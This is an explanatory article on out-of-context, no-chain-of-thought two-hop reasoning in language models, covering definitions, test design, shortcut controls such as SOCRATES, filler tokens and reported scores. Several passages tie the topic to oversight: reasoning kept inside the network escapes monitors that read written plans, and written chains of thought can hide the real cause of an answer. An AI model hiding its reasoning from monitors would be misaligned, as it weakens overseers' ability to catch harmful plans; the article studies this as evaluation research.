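# Out-of-context reasoning in large language models: testing for two-hop deduction without intermediate tokens, and what it shows about generalisation

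## What counts as out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a large language model reaches a conclusion that requires inference, but the inference appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's output. The standard example is the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model can answer in steps, writing that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. If the user asks for an immediate answer, it can also reply with only "Camilo José Cela". In that case, the model either worked out the year internally or remembered the pair from training text that mentioned Swift and Cela together.

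Evans (2026) introduces the subject with these two replies in a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*. The difference between them matters for oversight because people can read written reasoning and step in when it is leading to harm, but they can't do that with reasoning that stays inside the network. It also matters for judging what a model knows, because a model that can combine facts on its own may know things that no document in its training data states.

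The Swift question is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts that share an entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) introduce a notation for such questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. The head entity, e1, is the one named in the question (Taylor Swift). The bridge entity, e2, links the two facts and is described in the question but not named (1989, "the year that Taylor Swift was born"). The answer entity is e3 (Cela). Each fact is a relation from one entity to the next, so r1(e1) = e2 gives a person's birth year and r2(e2) = e3 gives that year's laureate. The answer to the two-hop question is therefore r2(r1(e1)). Of the 7,232 test cases in the paper's dataset, 4,484 ask for a prize winner in somebody's birth year, so the Swift question is fairly typical.

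### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software running the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

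The output depends on the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers (or blocks) that the input passes through in order. A layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another, so what the model computes at "Swift" can reach the end of the question. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that earlier research found that transformers store facts mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring blocks. A hidden state is the vector that a layer produces at one token position. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in a next token.

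Writing the steps down helps because of how a forward pass works. To answer at once, the model has to get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Cela on a single trip up the stack, and it cannot go back to a lower layer with the year in hand. If it writes "1989" first, the year becomes part of the input. The next pass then has the year available from the bottom layer up, and only the second fact is left to find. Reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer are a chain of thought. (A name like Cela's runs to several tokens and so takes several passes, but the first token or two already commit the model to one laureate.)

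Training puts facts into a model's weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and experimenters use it to teach a model invented facts that it cannot have seen before. The context window is the text the model can read while it answers, including its own output so far. Reading this text does not change the weights. Engineers often use "context window" for the size limit, as in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), where it means the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once.

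Many recent models write a long chain of thought that the user never sees. That text is still in the context window, so an answer that follows it counts as in-context reasoning. A test of out-of-context reasoning has to turn the chain of thought off.

### The definitions and where they came from

Evans defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires "non-trivial reasoning" when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. The reasoning may be logical or probabilistic, and it may happen in the forward pass or earlier, in training. The primer does not specify how much inference counts as non-trivial. Evans concedes that a tester often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or remembered, and describes the Swift answer only as "probably not memorized". Evans adds that other definitions exist, most of them narrower.

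The adjective is older than the noun it now goes with. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2023), in *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper, used it first. In a longer version that October, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, called the basic effect "out-of-context learning" and explained the choice. Their training data contained statements that tied a random string of characters to a famous person (xyz to Cleopatra, say) and, as separate documents, questions and answers about xyz. The statements never shared a context with the questions, yet they influenced the model's answers, and the name was meant to bring this out. It was also meant to prevent confusion with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Both reasons concern where the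 information is. Whether the model writes out its steps does not come into it. (The paper now goes by the title *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.)

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, September 2023) gave the first definition of out-of-context *reasoning*; Berglund and colleagues credit Krasheninnikov and colleagues for the term. They define it briefly as the ability to recall facts learned in training and use them at test time, even though the prompt is not directly related to them. Their stricter version, "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning", concerns a prompt x and a training document d whose connection is not obvious and can be seen only with a good understanding of both. A model M reasons out of context in this sense if d influences its output M(x), which presumes that M would have answered differently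 had it never trained on d or on another document with the same information. Berglund and colleagues say they have no rigorous account of "sophisticated" understanding, and acknowledge that nearly everything a language model does meets the definition to some degree, since it always draws on something outside the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues illustrate their definition with a model that replies in German to a question about the weather. The prompt might tell it to, or the model might be reproducing a training example that matches the prompt word for word. Or the prompt might mention only a company, Latent AI, while one training document says that Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and another says that Pangolin answers in German. Only the third case is out-of-context reasoning in their sense. The output is identical in all three, which is the basic difficulty in testing for it.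 They also forbid chain of thought at test time.

Later papers defined the term through their own experiments. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, use it for a model's ability to generalise to the implications of facts it was fine-tuned on. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model completes a sentence about the language of John Doe's city with "Japanese". Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, work with mathematical relations. The model sees the axioms, such as a < b and b < c, only in training, and the test prompt contains only the query, whether a < c. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), contrasts this with an in-context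 test, which puts both the axioms and the query in the prompt.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define out-of-context reasoning as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, and argue that the same mechanism produces both sound generalisation from new facts and hallucination. On this account, the conclusion need not be correct. Usage has since widened further. The literature review in Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) groups under one heading the recall of specific facts, models that can describe habits they picked up in training, and models that become generally harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. Used this broadly, the term is close to a synonym for surprising generalisation, so readers have to check what experiment each paper ran.

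### Premises and steps

Most of the confusion about these definitions comes from treating two separate conditions as one. The first is whether the premises are in the prompt or only in the weights, and the second is whether the model writes out its steps.

At a talk in December 2023, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2023), an audience member asked why the definition combined missing premises with missing chain of thought. Evans replied that the two could definitely be studied separately and that doing so was also interesting. The slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans), give two definitions. One requires that the premises be absent from the prompt and that the model use no chain of thought. A later slide defines the term simply as reasoning without chain of thought.

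The Swift question fits all four combinations.

| | Model writes its steps | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Premises in the prompt** | The prompt states Swift's birth year and lists the laureates by year. The model writes "1989, so Cela". | Same prompt. The model writes "Cela". |
| **Premises only in the weights** | The prompt is the bare question. The model writes out both facts, then "Cela". | The prompt is the bare question. The model writes "Cela". |

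Evans's 2026 definition covers both cells on the right. The primer's further examples confirm this, as they include the calculation 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), answered with no intermediate steps. The prompt contains every number the model needs.

Berglund and colleagues count only the lower right cell as out-of-context reasoning. Shaki and colleagues do the same in practice, since their axioms are in the training data and their models answer yes or no with no chain of thought. Feng and colleagues include only part of that cell, because they require at least one of the facts to come from fine-tuning. Taken literally, their definition excludes the Swift question as people normally ask it, because the model learned both facts in pretraining. Their definition doesn't mention written steps, but their measurement leaves no room for them, because it ranks the correct continuation against other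 candidates directly after the prompt. Judging by the reasons Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave for the name, their original term "out-of-context learning" covers the whole bottom row.

The evidence suggests that the distinction between the two right-hand cells matters a great deal. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of facts from Wikidata. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, every model combined them correctly at least 94% of the time for chains of up to three facts. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they succeeded 37–64% of the time on chains of two facts and at most 12% of the time on chains of four or more, even though they had learned every fact involved. Much of the difficulty in the lower right cell evidently comes from having to recall the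 premises.

A small model can fail to combine facts even when it has nothing to recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes what may be the easiest two-hop test so far. The prompt contains all the necessary facts in seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. Models with 8 billion parameters (weights), trained on a trillion tokens, did poorly. The best of them, the transformers, scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. The *ImplicitHop* models also performed badly on longer chains. With six facts in the prompt, Kimi scored 29% and the other two fell to chance.

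The rows of the table can overlap, because facts about real people can be in both the prompt and the weights. When the *ImplicitHop* test used real names, accuracy on six-fact chains was 36–71%, well above the scores with invented names. Testing the upper right cell alone therefore requires invented names. The columns can overlap too. A model told to answer directly may still write "1989: Camilo José Cela". A strict test, such as Yang and colleagues', excludes that reply because it includes the bridge entity.

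Evans's broad definition is reasonable to keep because it captures what most people care about, which is reasoning that nobody can read. But a score reported under it means little unless the reader knows which row it came from.

### The contrast with in-context learning

The primer treats "in-context reasoning" and "in-context learning" as synonyms, but elsewhere they differ. In-context learning usually means that a model works out what to do from a few worked examples in its prompt, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and this requires no written reasoning. Suppose a prompt shows ten pairs of numbers, x and f(x), and asks the model to give f(x) for an eleventh number immediately. The model has to infer the function without writing the inference in its context window, so the example literally meets Evans's definition of out-of-context reasoning, though hardly anyone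 would call it that. It belongs with the sum in the upper right cell and is probably best described as in-context learning without chain of thought.

Putting the premises in the weights instead of the prompt changes three things. The first is how much material can bear on an answer. A prompt has a maximum length, but training data effectively doesn't. In *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a prompt held at most 200 relevant examples, while fine-tuning used up to 32,000. But the model then has to find the right facts among everything else it has learned, whereas in a prompt someone has already picked them out.

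When the inference can happen also depends on where the premises are. If they are in the prompt, it can only happen after the model receives them. If they are in the training data, there are two possibilities, which Evans described in the 2023 talk. The model may store the facts separately and retrieve them one after another in the forward pass, as people usually assume for the Swift question. Or it may have combined them during training, so that the conclusion is already in the weights and needs only a single lookup. Evans thought the second was more likely for long chains, since a model could hardly retrieve a hundred premises in sequence before producing its first word. The two can also work together.

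A model will give the same reply about the link between Swift and Cela whether it derived the link in training, looks up 1989 when asked, or once read a web page with both names on it. Only the first two count as out-of-context reasoning. To help tell these cases apart, Evans suggested training one model on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", training another on the first two only, and checking whether the second comes to resemble the first in its behaviour and its internal representations of "A implies C". If it does, it has inferred the missing statement by itself, though the comparison would not show when it did so.

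The last difference is that an observer can read the steps in a chain of thought, whereas finding the steps in out-of-context reasoning requires examining the network itself. If the model writes that Swift was born in 1990, a reader can see why it named the wrong laureate, and if an AI agent writes out a plan to cause damage, a monitor can stop it before it acts. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions for this reason. If models could not manage even two steps without writing them down, that would be some evidence that they would also have to write out elaborate harmful plans.

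The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the steps a model writes are not always the ones that produced its answer. Terry's review cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that used examples in the prompt to bias models towards wrong answers. The models then wrote chains of thought that justified those answers without mentioning the bias. Similarly, a model that writes "1989" before answering "Cela" may have computed the answer before it wrote the year.

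### Deductive and inductive forms

In the deductive form, a model combines separate facts to reach a conclusion that follows from them, as when it uses Swift's birth year and the list of laureates to get to Cela. In the inductive form, it uses a pattern across many training documents to infer something that none of them states. For example, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", and the model could then identify the city as Paris.

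## Setting a two-hop question and scoring the answer

A test of the deductive form starts with two facts, r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3. The tester first asks the model for each fact separately (in what year was Taylor Swift born, and who won the literature Nobel in 1989?), then asks the combined question (who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born?). The model must answer the combined question immediately, without writing any intermediate steps, and the tester checks its answer against a list of accepted names for e3. A question can test whether the model combines the two facts only if the model knows both, because a model with the wrong birth year for Swift will name the wrong laureate even if it combines the facts correctly.

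### Choosing the facts

Each relation should have exactly one answer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a test from facts that models already know and left out years in which several people shared a Nobel Prize. The answers also need to vary, so Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

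A two-hop question must require the model to look up the bridge entity. Text so often introduces Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that the phrase is practically another name for him, so a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two. A question can also fail because two entities share a name. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) has an example in its dataset that goes from the Toyota Alphard to its maker, then to the city where the maker has its headquarters. The maker and the city are both called Toyota, so a model that stopped after the first hop would still give the correct answer.

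Asking the combined question again with written steps allowed can help identify badly worded questions, since a model that still fails may have been given one. Greenblatt reports this check for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 96.8% of the two-hop questions right with reasoning and 99.7% of the single facts. Nearly all of that model's failures without reasoning therefore come from having to answer at once. Older models such as GPT-4, which got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, may also have failed because they lacked some of the facts.

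### Keeping the steps out

The simplest way to keep a model from writing out intermediate steps is to tell it to give only the final answer, but it may ignore the instruction. A fill-in-the-blank prompt leaves less room for explanation. For example, a sentence about the year Scarlett Johansson was born can stop after "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of", so that the country's name should come next. Such a prompt also works on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions.

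Few-shot examples are solved questions placed before the real one to show the model what a reply should look like. Khandelwal and Pavlick use ten examples and omit the wording of the question. Their prompt lists book titles, each followed by a year, and the model has to infer that the year is when the book's author was born. This format doesn't prompt the model to explain its answer, but it does require the model to work out the question from the examples as well as perform the two lookups.

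Some developers' interfaces also let the tester write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, prefill "Answer:" so that the next token is part of the answer. Three of the 13 models they test (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5) don't allow prefilling.

The prompt affects the score. On questions that ask for the sum of two numbers the model must recall, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with no examples in the prompt and 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. A comparison between two models should therefore use the same prompt for both.

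Some replies still state the bridge entity before the answer. Given the Johansson prompt, a model may write "1984, United States". The country is right, but after writing the year the model had only one fact left to recall. Searching the reply for the bridge entity and its aliases will catch most such cases.

Testers differ on how to score replies that leak the intermediate answer, here the year. Yang and colleagues exclude them. Greenblatt marks a reply wrong if anything comes before the final answer, apart from stock openings such as "the answer is". If a model tends to write the year on harder questions, excluding those replies overstates its accuracy, while marking them wrong penalises it for questions it might have got right without writing the year. Reporting the number of leaks lets readers calculate both scores.

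Scorers usually mark the remaining replies correct only if they exactly match an entry in a list of aliases, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. The list has to treat "USA" and "United States" as the same answer, or the score will partly measure which name a model tends to use. A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the right name would also accept a reply that lists four laureates when only one is correct.

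### Hidden reasoning

Newer models can also write out the intermediate step in a hidden chain of thought, which many developers let the tester turn off. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes the usual routine of disabling the reasoning settings and replacing any request for an explanation with an instruction to give only the final answer.

The instruction may not be enough by itself, because a short reply can follow hidden reasoning. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested six of the newest closed models on two-option questions about images. Three ran with reasoning switched off, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra reasoned before they answered. In one case, Claude used 196 hidden tokens to choose between the two options. No reasoning-token count was available for Gemini-4-Argon, so testers cannot use one to exclude affected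 replies. A "direct" score for a current closed model means little without the reasoning setting and, where the developer supplies it, the reasoning-token count for each reply.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off reasoning, so Greenblatt prefilled the reply, showed the model 20 solved examples, capped the output at 20 tokens and marked as wrong any reply that came back with reasoning attached. The service that relays the requests might sometimes have withheld the reasoning, and Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the results at a little under 10%. There is decent evidence against such inflation, since Gemini scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning would have made easy, and raising the output cap barely changed its scores.

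Open-weight models allow a better method because the tester controls the whole input. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) kept the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 from writing a chain of thought by prefilling the markers that open and close it, with nothing between them.

### Filler tokens

A tester can put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. These tokens are the same for every question and state no step of the reasoning, but they can raise accuracy. Greenblatt found that adding the numbers raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 46% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 17% to 31% for Claude Opus 4.

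The benefit from filler tokens is fairly new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler, and asked whether a transformer could use it even in principle. Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, to judge whether any three items in a list of digit strings add up to zero in every position (counting modulo 10, so that 7 + 3 makes 0). With dots before the answer, it reached 100% accuracy, while models without dots failed even after five times as many training steps. But the model learned to use the dots only if its training data also contained written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. Ordinary step-by-step solutions did not teach it to do so. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

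That restriction to independent sums arises because filler makes the computation wider but not deeper. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, where it can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions. But a dot can't return a result to the first layer, as a written "1989" does. In complexity theory terms, a transformer with a reasonable number of filler tokens stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, whereas a long enough chain of thought can let it solve problems outside that class.

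Brauer and colleagues studied what two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do at the filler positions. One task is a two-hop question that ends with a spelling step, such as finding the last letter of the name of Haryana's capital. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Another task asks for the sum of two atomic numbers. To see the intermediate values, they used the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from the middle of the network through the final step that normally turns hidden states into words. The first atomic number appeared at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

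A value can be readable without affecting the answer, so the researchers also took pairs of questions that differed in one remembered fact and copied the stored attention data for the filler dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question the data came from then rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases, so the dots were carrying information about the particular question.

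Filler tokens can help even when the model can't use their positions to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, and on one multiplication task (Qwen3-235B with no examples in the prompt) the gain remained. Filler can also lower accuracy. Lists of animals or colours took Qwen3.5-397B from about 90% to nearly zero on multiplication, largely because the model began writing at length instead of giving a short answer.

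An answer given after filler counts as out-of-context reasoning by Evans's definition, since the inference is nowhere in the context window. Greenblatt counts it as a single forward pass because the network processes the question and the prefilled filler together. It isn't quite the immediate answer that the standard test requires, though, so it makes sense to report both scores, as Greenblatt does. The score without filler is the one to compare with older work, while the score with filler is closer to what a model could do in ordinary use, where some irrelevant text can usually serve as filler.

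### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known score for two-hop questions, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets both single facts right. They measured it on the GPT-3 family with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. As the models grew, their recall of single facts improved faster than their ability to combine them, so the gap did not shrink.

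In later model families, the gap shrinks as models grow. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on four tasks, two of them factual, and found that it fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models (1 billion and 405 billion parameters) and from 74% to 49% across OLMo 2. The returns diminished with size, and Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick also report a gap of 18% for o4-mini, against 49% for GPT-4o, but they allowed o4-mini up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, so its figure reflects in-context reasoning.

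The gap is an imperfect measure of reasoning because every correct answer counts as a successful combination of the two facts. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is asked where an Olympics took place will narrow the gap by luck.

### Latent composability

Yang and colleagues' measure, latent composability, deals with this by removing the doubtful questions first. Let K be the set of questions whose two facts the model knows, G those it can guess without using both facts, U those with an unusable reply (a leaked bridge entity, for instance) and C those it answers correctly at once. Then

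S = K − (G ∪ U)

latent composability = |C ∩ S| / |S|

where the bars mean "number of questions in". The next section explains how to find G.

In an invented example, a tester gives model A 1,000 two-hop questions. For 600 of them, the model states both facts correctly when asked for each separately. The tester removes 90 of the 600 as guessable, and none for stating the intermediate answer, because no reply does so. Model A answers 51 of the remaining 510 questions correctly, so its latent composability is 51/510, or 10%.

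Suppose that model A also got 81 of the 90 guessable questions right, along with 68 of the 400 for which it lacked a fact. It then has 200 correct answers out of 1,000, a raw accuracy of 20%, which is twice its latent composability. About three quarters of those correct answers are no evidence that it combined two facts. Raw accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order, as a second invented model shows.

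| Invented data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both facts known | 600 | 200 |
| Removed as guessable | 90 | 20 |
| Left to score | 510 | 180 |
| Correct among those left | 51 | 54 |
| **Latent composability** | **10%** | **30%** |
| Correct among all 1,000 | 200 | 120 |
| **Raw accuracy** | **20%** | **12%** |
| Compositionality gap | 78% | 64% |

Model A has higher raw accuracy because it has learned more facts. The two percentages are for different questions, so model B's much higher percentage doesn't yet show that it is better at combining the facts it has learned. Model B has learned few facts, and they are probably famous ones, which may be easier to combine. Comparative scoring removes this difference by using only the questions that are in S for every model compared. Suppose there are 160 of these, and model A answers 44 correctly (27.5%)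 and model B answers 48 (30%). Most of B's lead has gone, and the rest could be chance, because with so few questions the margin of error on each score is about seven points.

Real scores can change this much with the choice of facts. On Greenblatt's main set of two-hop questions, with filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and Claude Opus 4 scored 31%. On a subset limited to facts that Greenblatt thought more prominent, they scored 53% and 52%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes the difference to Gemini being much better at recalling obscure award winners. These are raw accuracies, so they cannot separate better recall from a better ability to combine facts. Comparative scoring could separate the two, but it would leave fewer questions and favour facts that the least knowledgeable model knows.

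## Ruling out remembered answers and lucky guesses

Many natural-sounding two-hop questions have a shortcut, which is a way to reach the right answer without combining the two facts. Yang and colleagues' question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born has one. A model could answer "United States" even if it had never learned that she was born in 1984.

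### Two shortcuts

One shortcut is a learned link between e1 and e3. Johansson is an American actress, so many web pages contain both her name and "United States". A model trained on those pages may produce the country after her name whatever the question is, even if none of the pages mentions the Olympics.

A model can also guess from the wording of the second relation. Only about twenty countries have hosted the Summer Olympics, and the United States has done so four times, more than any other. If a tester asks which country hosted the Games in the year a person was born, using people born in 1980, 1984, 1988, 1992, 1996 and 2000, a model that always answers "United States" will be right for two of the six years.

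A question about Rihanna, who was born in 1988, is a better test. The answer is South Korea, which is neither the most frequent host nor a country that people often mention when writing about her. A correct reply is therefore much better evidence that the model used her birth year.

A tester who has the training data can estimate how much accuracy each shortcut could produce. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) does this for models trained on a known collection of facts. In 528 of 6,133 two-hop test questions, a single fact in the collection also linked e1 directly to e3, so learning these links could account for an accuracy of at most 8.6%. A second, larger set of questions gave almost the same figure. A model relying on these links would probably score lower, because it would still have to pick the right entity from all those linked to e1. For guessing, the paper calculates the score a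 model would get by always giving the most common answer of the right type for the second relation. Any accuracy above these baselines needs another explanation.

Correct answers to real-world questions are much harder to interpret. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that when models correctly answered questions from two existing datasets, TwoHopFact and MuSiQue, their internal representations showed a direct dependency between the subject of the question and the final answer. The paper treats this as a general property of models that succeed at two-hop reasoning. But a link memorised from pages that name both entities might look much the same, so the result is hard to interpret unless the tester first removes the questions that such pages could answer.

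### How SOCRATES removes them

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning") to rule out remembered answers and lucky guesses. They first chose relations and facts so that a question's subject and its answer would rarely appear together in text. A film's title and its director's home country often appear in the same review, but few writers have a reason to mention a singer together with the literature laureate from the singer's birth year. They also removed cases that a model could answer from a partial match between names, as with Toyota the company and Toyota the city.

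The main safeguard is a co-occurrence filter, which drops a question if its head and answer entities appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents of the kind used to train language models. The filter would drop the Johansson question. It might also drop the Rihanna question, because a single page of her tour dates could include Seoul, South Korea, even if it contains nothing about her birth or the Olympics. The filter is deliberately strict, and 7,232 cases remained.

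The filter doesn't stop a model from guessing, and different models guess differently. Yang and colleagues therefore test each model separately with ablated prompts, which omit information needed to answer the question. If the prompt asks which country hosted the Olympics in the year of someone's birth, without saying whose, the model can't deduce the answer. A model that still gives the expected country can guess it from the rest of the wording, so the question goes into G, the set of guessable questions that latent composability excludes. Keeping Johansson's name but removing the mention of her birth would instead catch guesses based on what the model associates with her.

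This can remove some real successes. A model that answers "United States" to the ablated prompt might have worked out 1984 when it saw the full question, and the tester has no way to tell. The loss is acceptable because the test is meant to find cases that are hard to explain without two-hop deduction.

Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts, and that testing without the controls gave scores about three times higher. Shortcuts probably explain only part of this difference. Famous people appear in more documents, so the filter removes them more often and leaves questions about more obscure people. Models may be worse at combining obscure facts even when they know them.

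### Lucky answers to the single facts

Luck can also affect the check on what the model knows. A model might give the right birth year once and get it wrong when the tester rephrases the question. If the test includes a two-hop question that relies on that year, a wrong answer will look like a failure to combine known facts, even if the model didn't reliably know the year.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, make this criticism of SOCRATES and similar tests. They asked open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters for each fact in several wordings, and accepted a question only if the model answered every wording correctly. This removed 15–44% of the questions that had passed the usual single check. Leaving those questions in raised the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

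An error of that size can't explain the low scores on SOCRATES. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.6%. If 44% of the questions it was scored on rested on facts it only half knew, and it failed all of them, removing them would raise its score to about 14%.

Yu and colleagues' results also show why the number of possible answers matters. Their simplest questions ask which of two events came first, such as the invention of the telephone or of flight. DeepHermes-3 got 9 of the 19 such questions whose facts it reliably knew wrong. Guessing would do about as well, so there is no sign that it compared the dates. Qwen3-8B got all 17 of its questions right, which would be very unlikely by guessing.

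### What the models of 2024 scored

With both shortcuts controlled for, the leading models of 2024 did badly. GPT-4o's latent composability was 7.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 8.4%. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8%, so its failures came mostly from having to answer without them.

The overall figure hides an enormous difference between types of question. When the bridge entity was a country, the best models scored over 80%. When it was a year, they scored about 6%. (The abstract of the version published in July 2025 gives 80% and 5%.)

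The overall score is low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 cases (96%) have a year as the bridge. The other 257 cover every other type of bridge, including countries. A model that scored 6% on the year questions and 80% on all the others would average less than 9%, close to what GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored. If the country and year questions counted equally, the same model would score 43%. Neither average is a good measure of how well a model combines facts in general, so a tester should report the score for each type of bridge separately.

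The country score is also less certain than the year score. It comes from only some of those 257 cases, and fewer remain once the tester removes questions that rely on facts the model doesn't know or whose answers it can guess. If 100 questions remained, an 80% score would have a margin of error of about eight points. Even 72% is far above 6%, so the difference is not in doubt.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between countries and years to the training text. Text often combines facts about a country with other facts, which gives a model practice in using countries as an intermediate step, but it seldom does this with years. The number of possible intermediate answers is unlikely to be the reason, since there are about as many countries as birth years of well-known modern people. The intermediate answer also shows up more often in hidden states for the types of question with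 higher scores, which fits the idea that models handle countries and years differently.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on text describing 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, while the rest appeared only in separate facts. In the most successful run, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from the first group whom it hadn't seen in fine-tuning. For the second group, it answered 1% correctly, although it knew 82% of the single facts about them.

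This supports the view that exposure to combined facts matters, but it doesn't establish why countries are easier. The 76% may include some remembered answers, because the model had already seen combined facts about those people in pretraining. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether ordinary documents, in which related facts merely appear near each other, have the same effect as sentences written to combine them.

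### What the filter cannot guarantee

The developers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have not published their training data, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a stand-in for it. The real data may include licensed books, private collections or text written by other models. For example, a trivia site with a page for each year, listing celebrities born that year and its prize winners, would put Taylor Swift and Camilo José Cela on the same page. If a closed model trained on such a site and the filter's documents didn't include it, the question would stay in the test and the model might remember the answer. A search for names can also miss nicknames, other spellings and pages in other languages.

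These gaps matter more for high scores than for low ones. Any undetected remembered answers would have raised the scores, so the models' real ability to combine facts through a year was, if anything, below 6%. The country result is less reliable because few questions use a country as the bridge, so a modest number of undetected links could account for a good part of the score.

To get around the problem, Yang and colleagues used OLMo, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the training data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. For any checkpoint, a researcher can look up whether e1 and e3 had already appeared together, without needing a stand-in. Yang and colleagues saw the model begin to answer two-hop questions correctly without written steps as pretraining went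 on.

This is the cleanest evidence in the study that ordinary pretraining can produce the ability, because it removes the doubt about hidden documents. But the number of questions is small, and OLMo is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, so it knows both facts less often. The result makes it more believable that some of the closed models' successes were real, but it isn't enough to estimate reliably how many.

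### Newer models

The SOCRATES scores do not cover current models, and there don't seem to be any published results for models from 2025 and 2026 on SOCRATES or on other real-world questions with a comparable co-occurrence filter. Running the old questions on a new model would not fully rule out remembered answers, because text linking a question's two entities may have appeared since 2024, and the model may have trained on the test questions.

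Several tests with weaker controls cover newer models, which score much higher. Greenblatt's test, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, combines facts that have no natural connection. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. A chemistry text is unlikely to mention the laureate. Even without filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions correctly.

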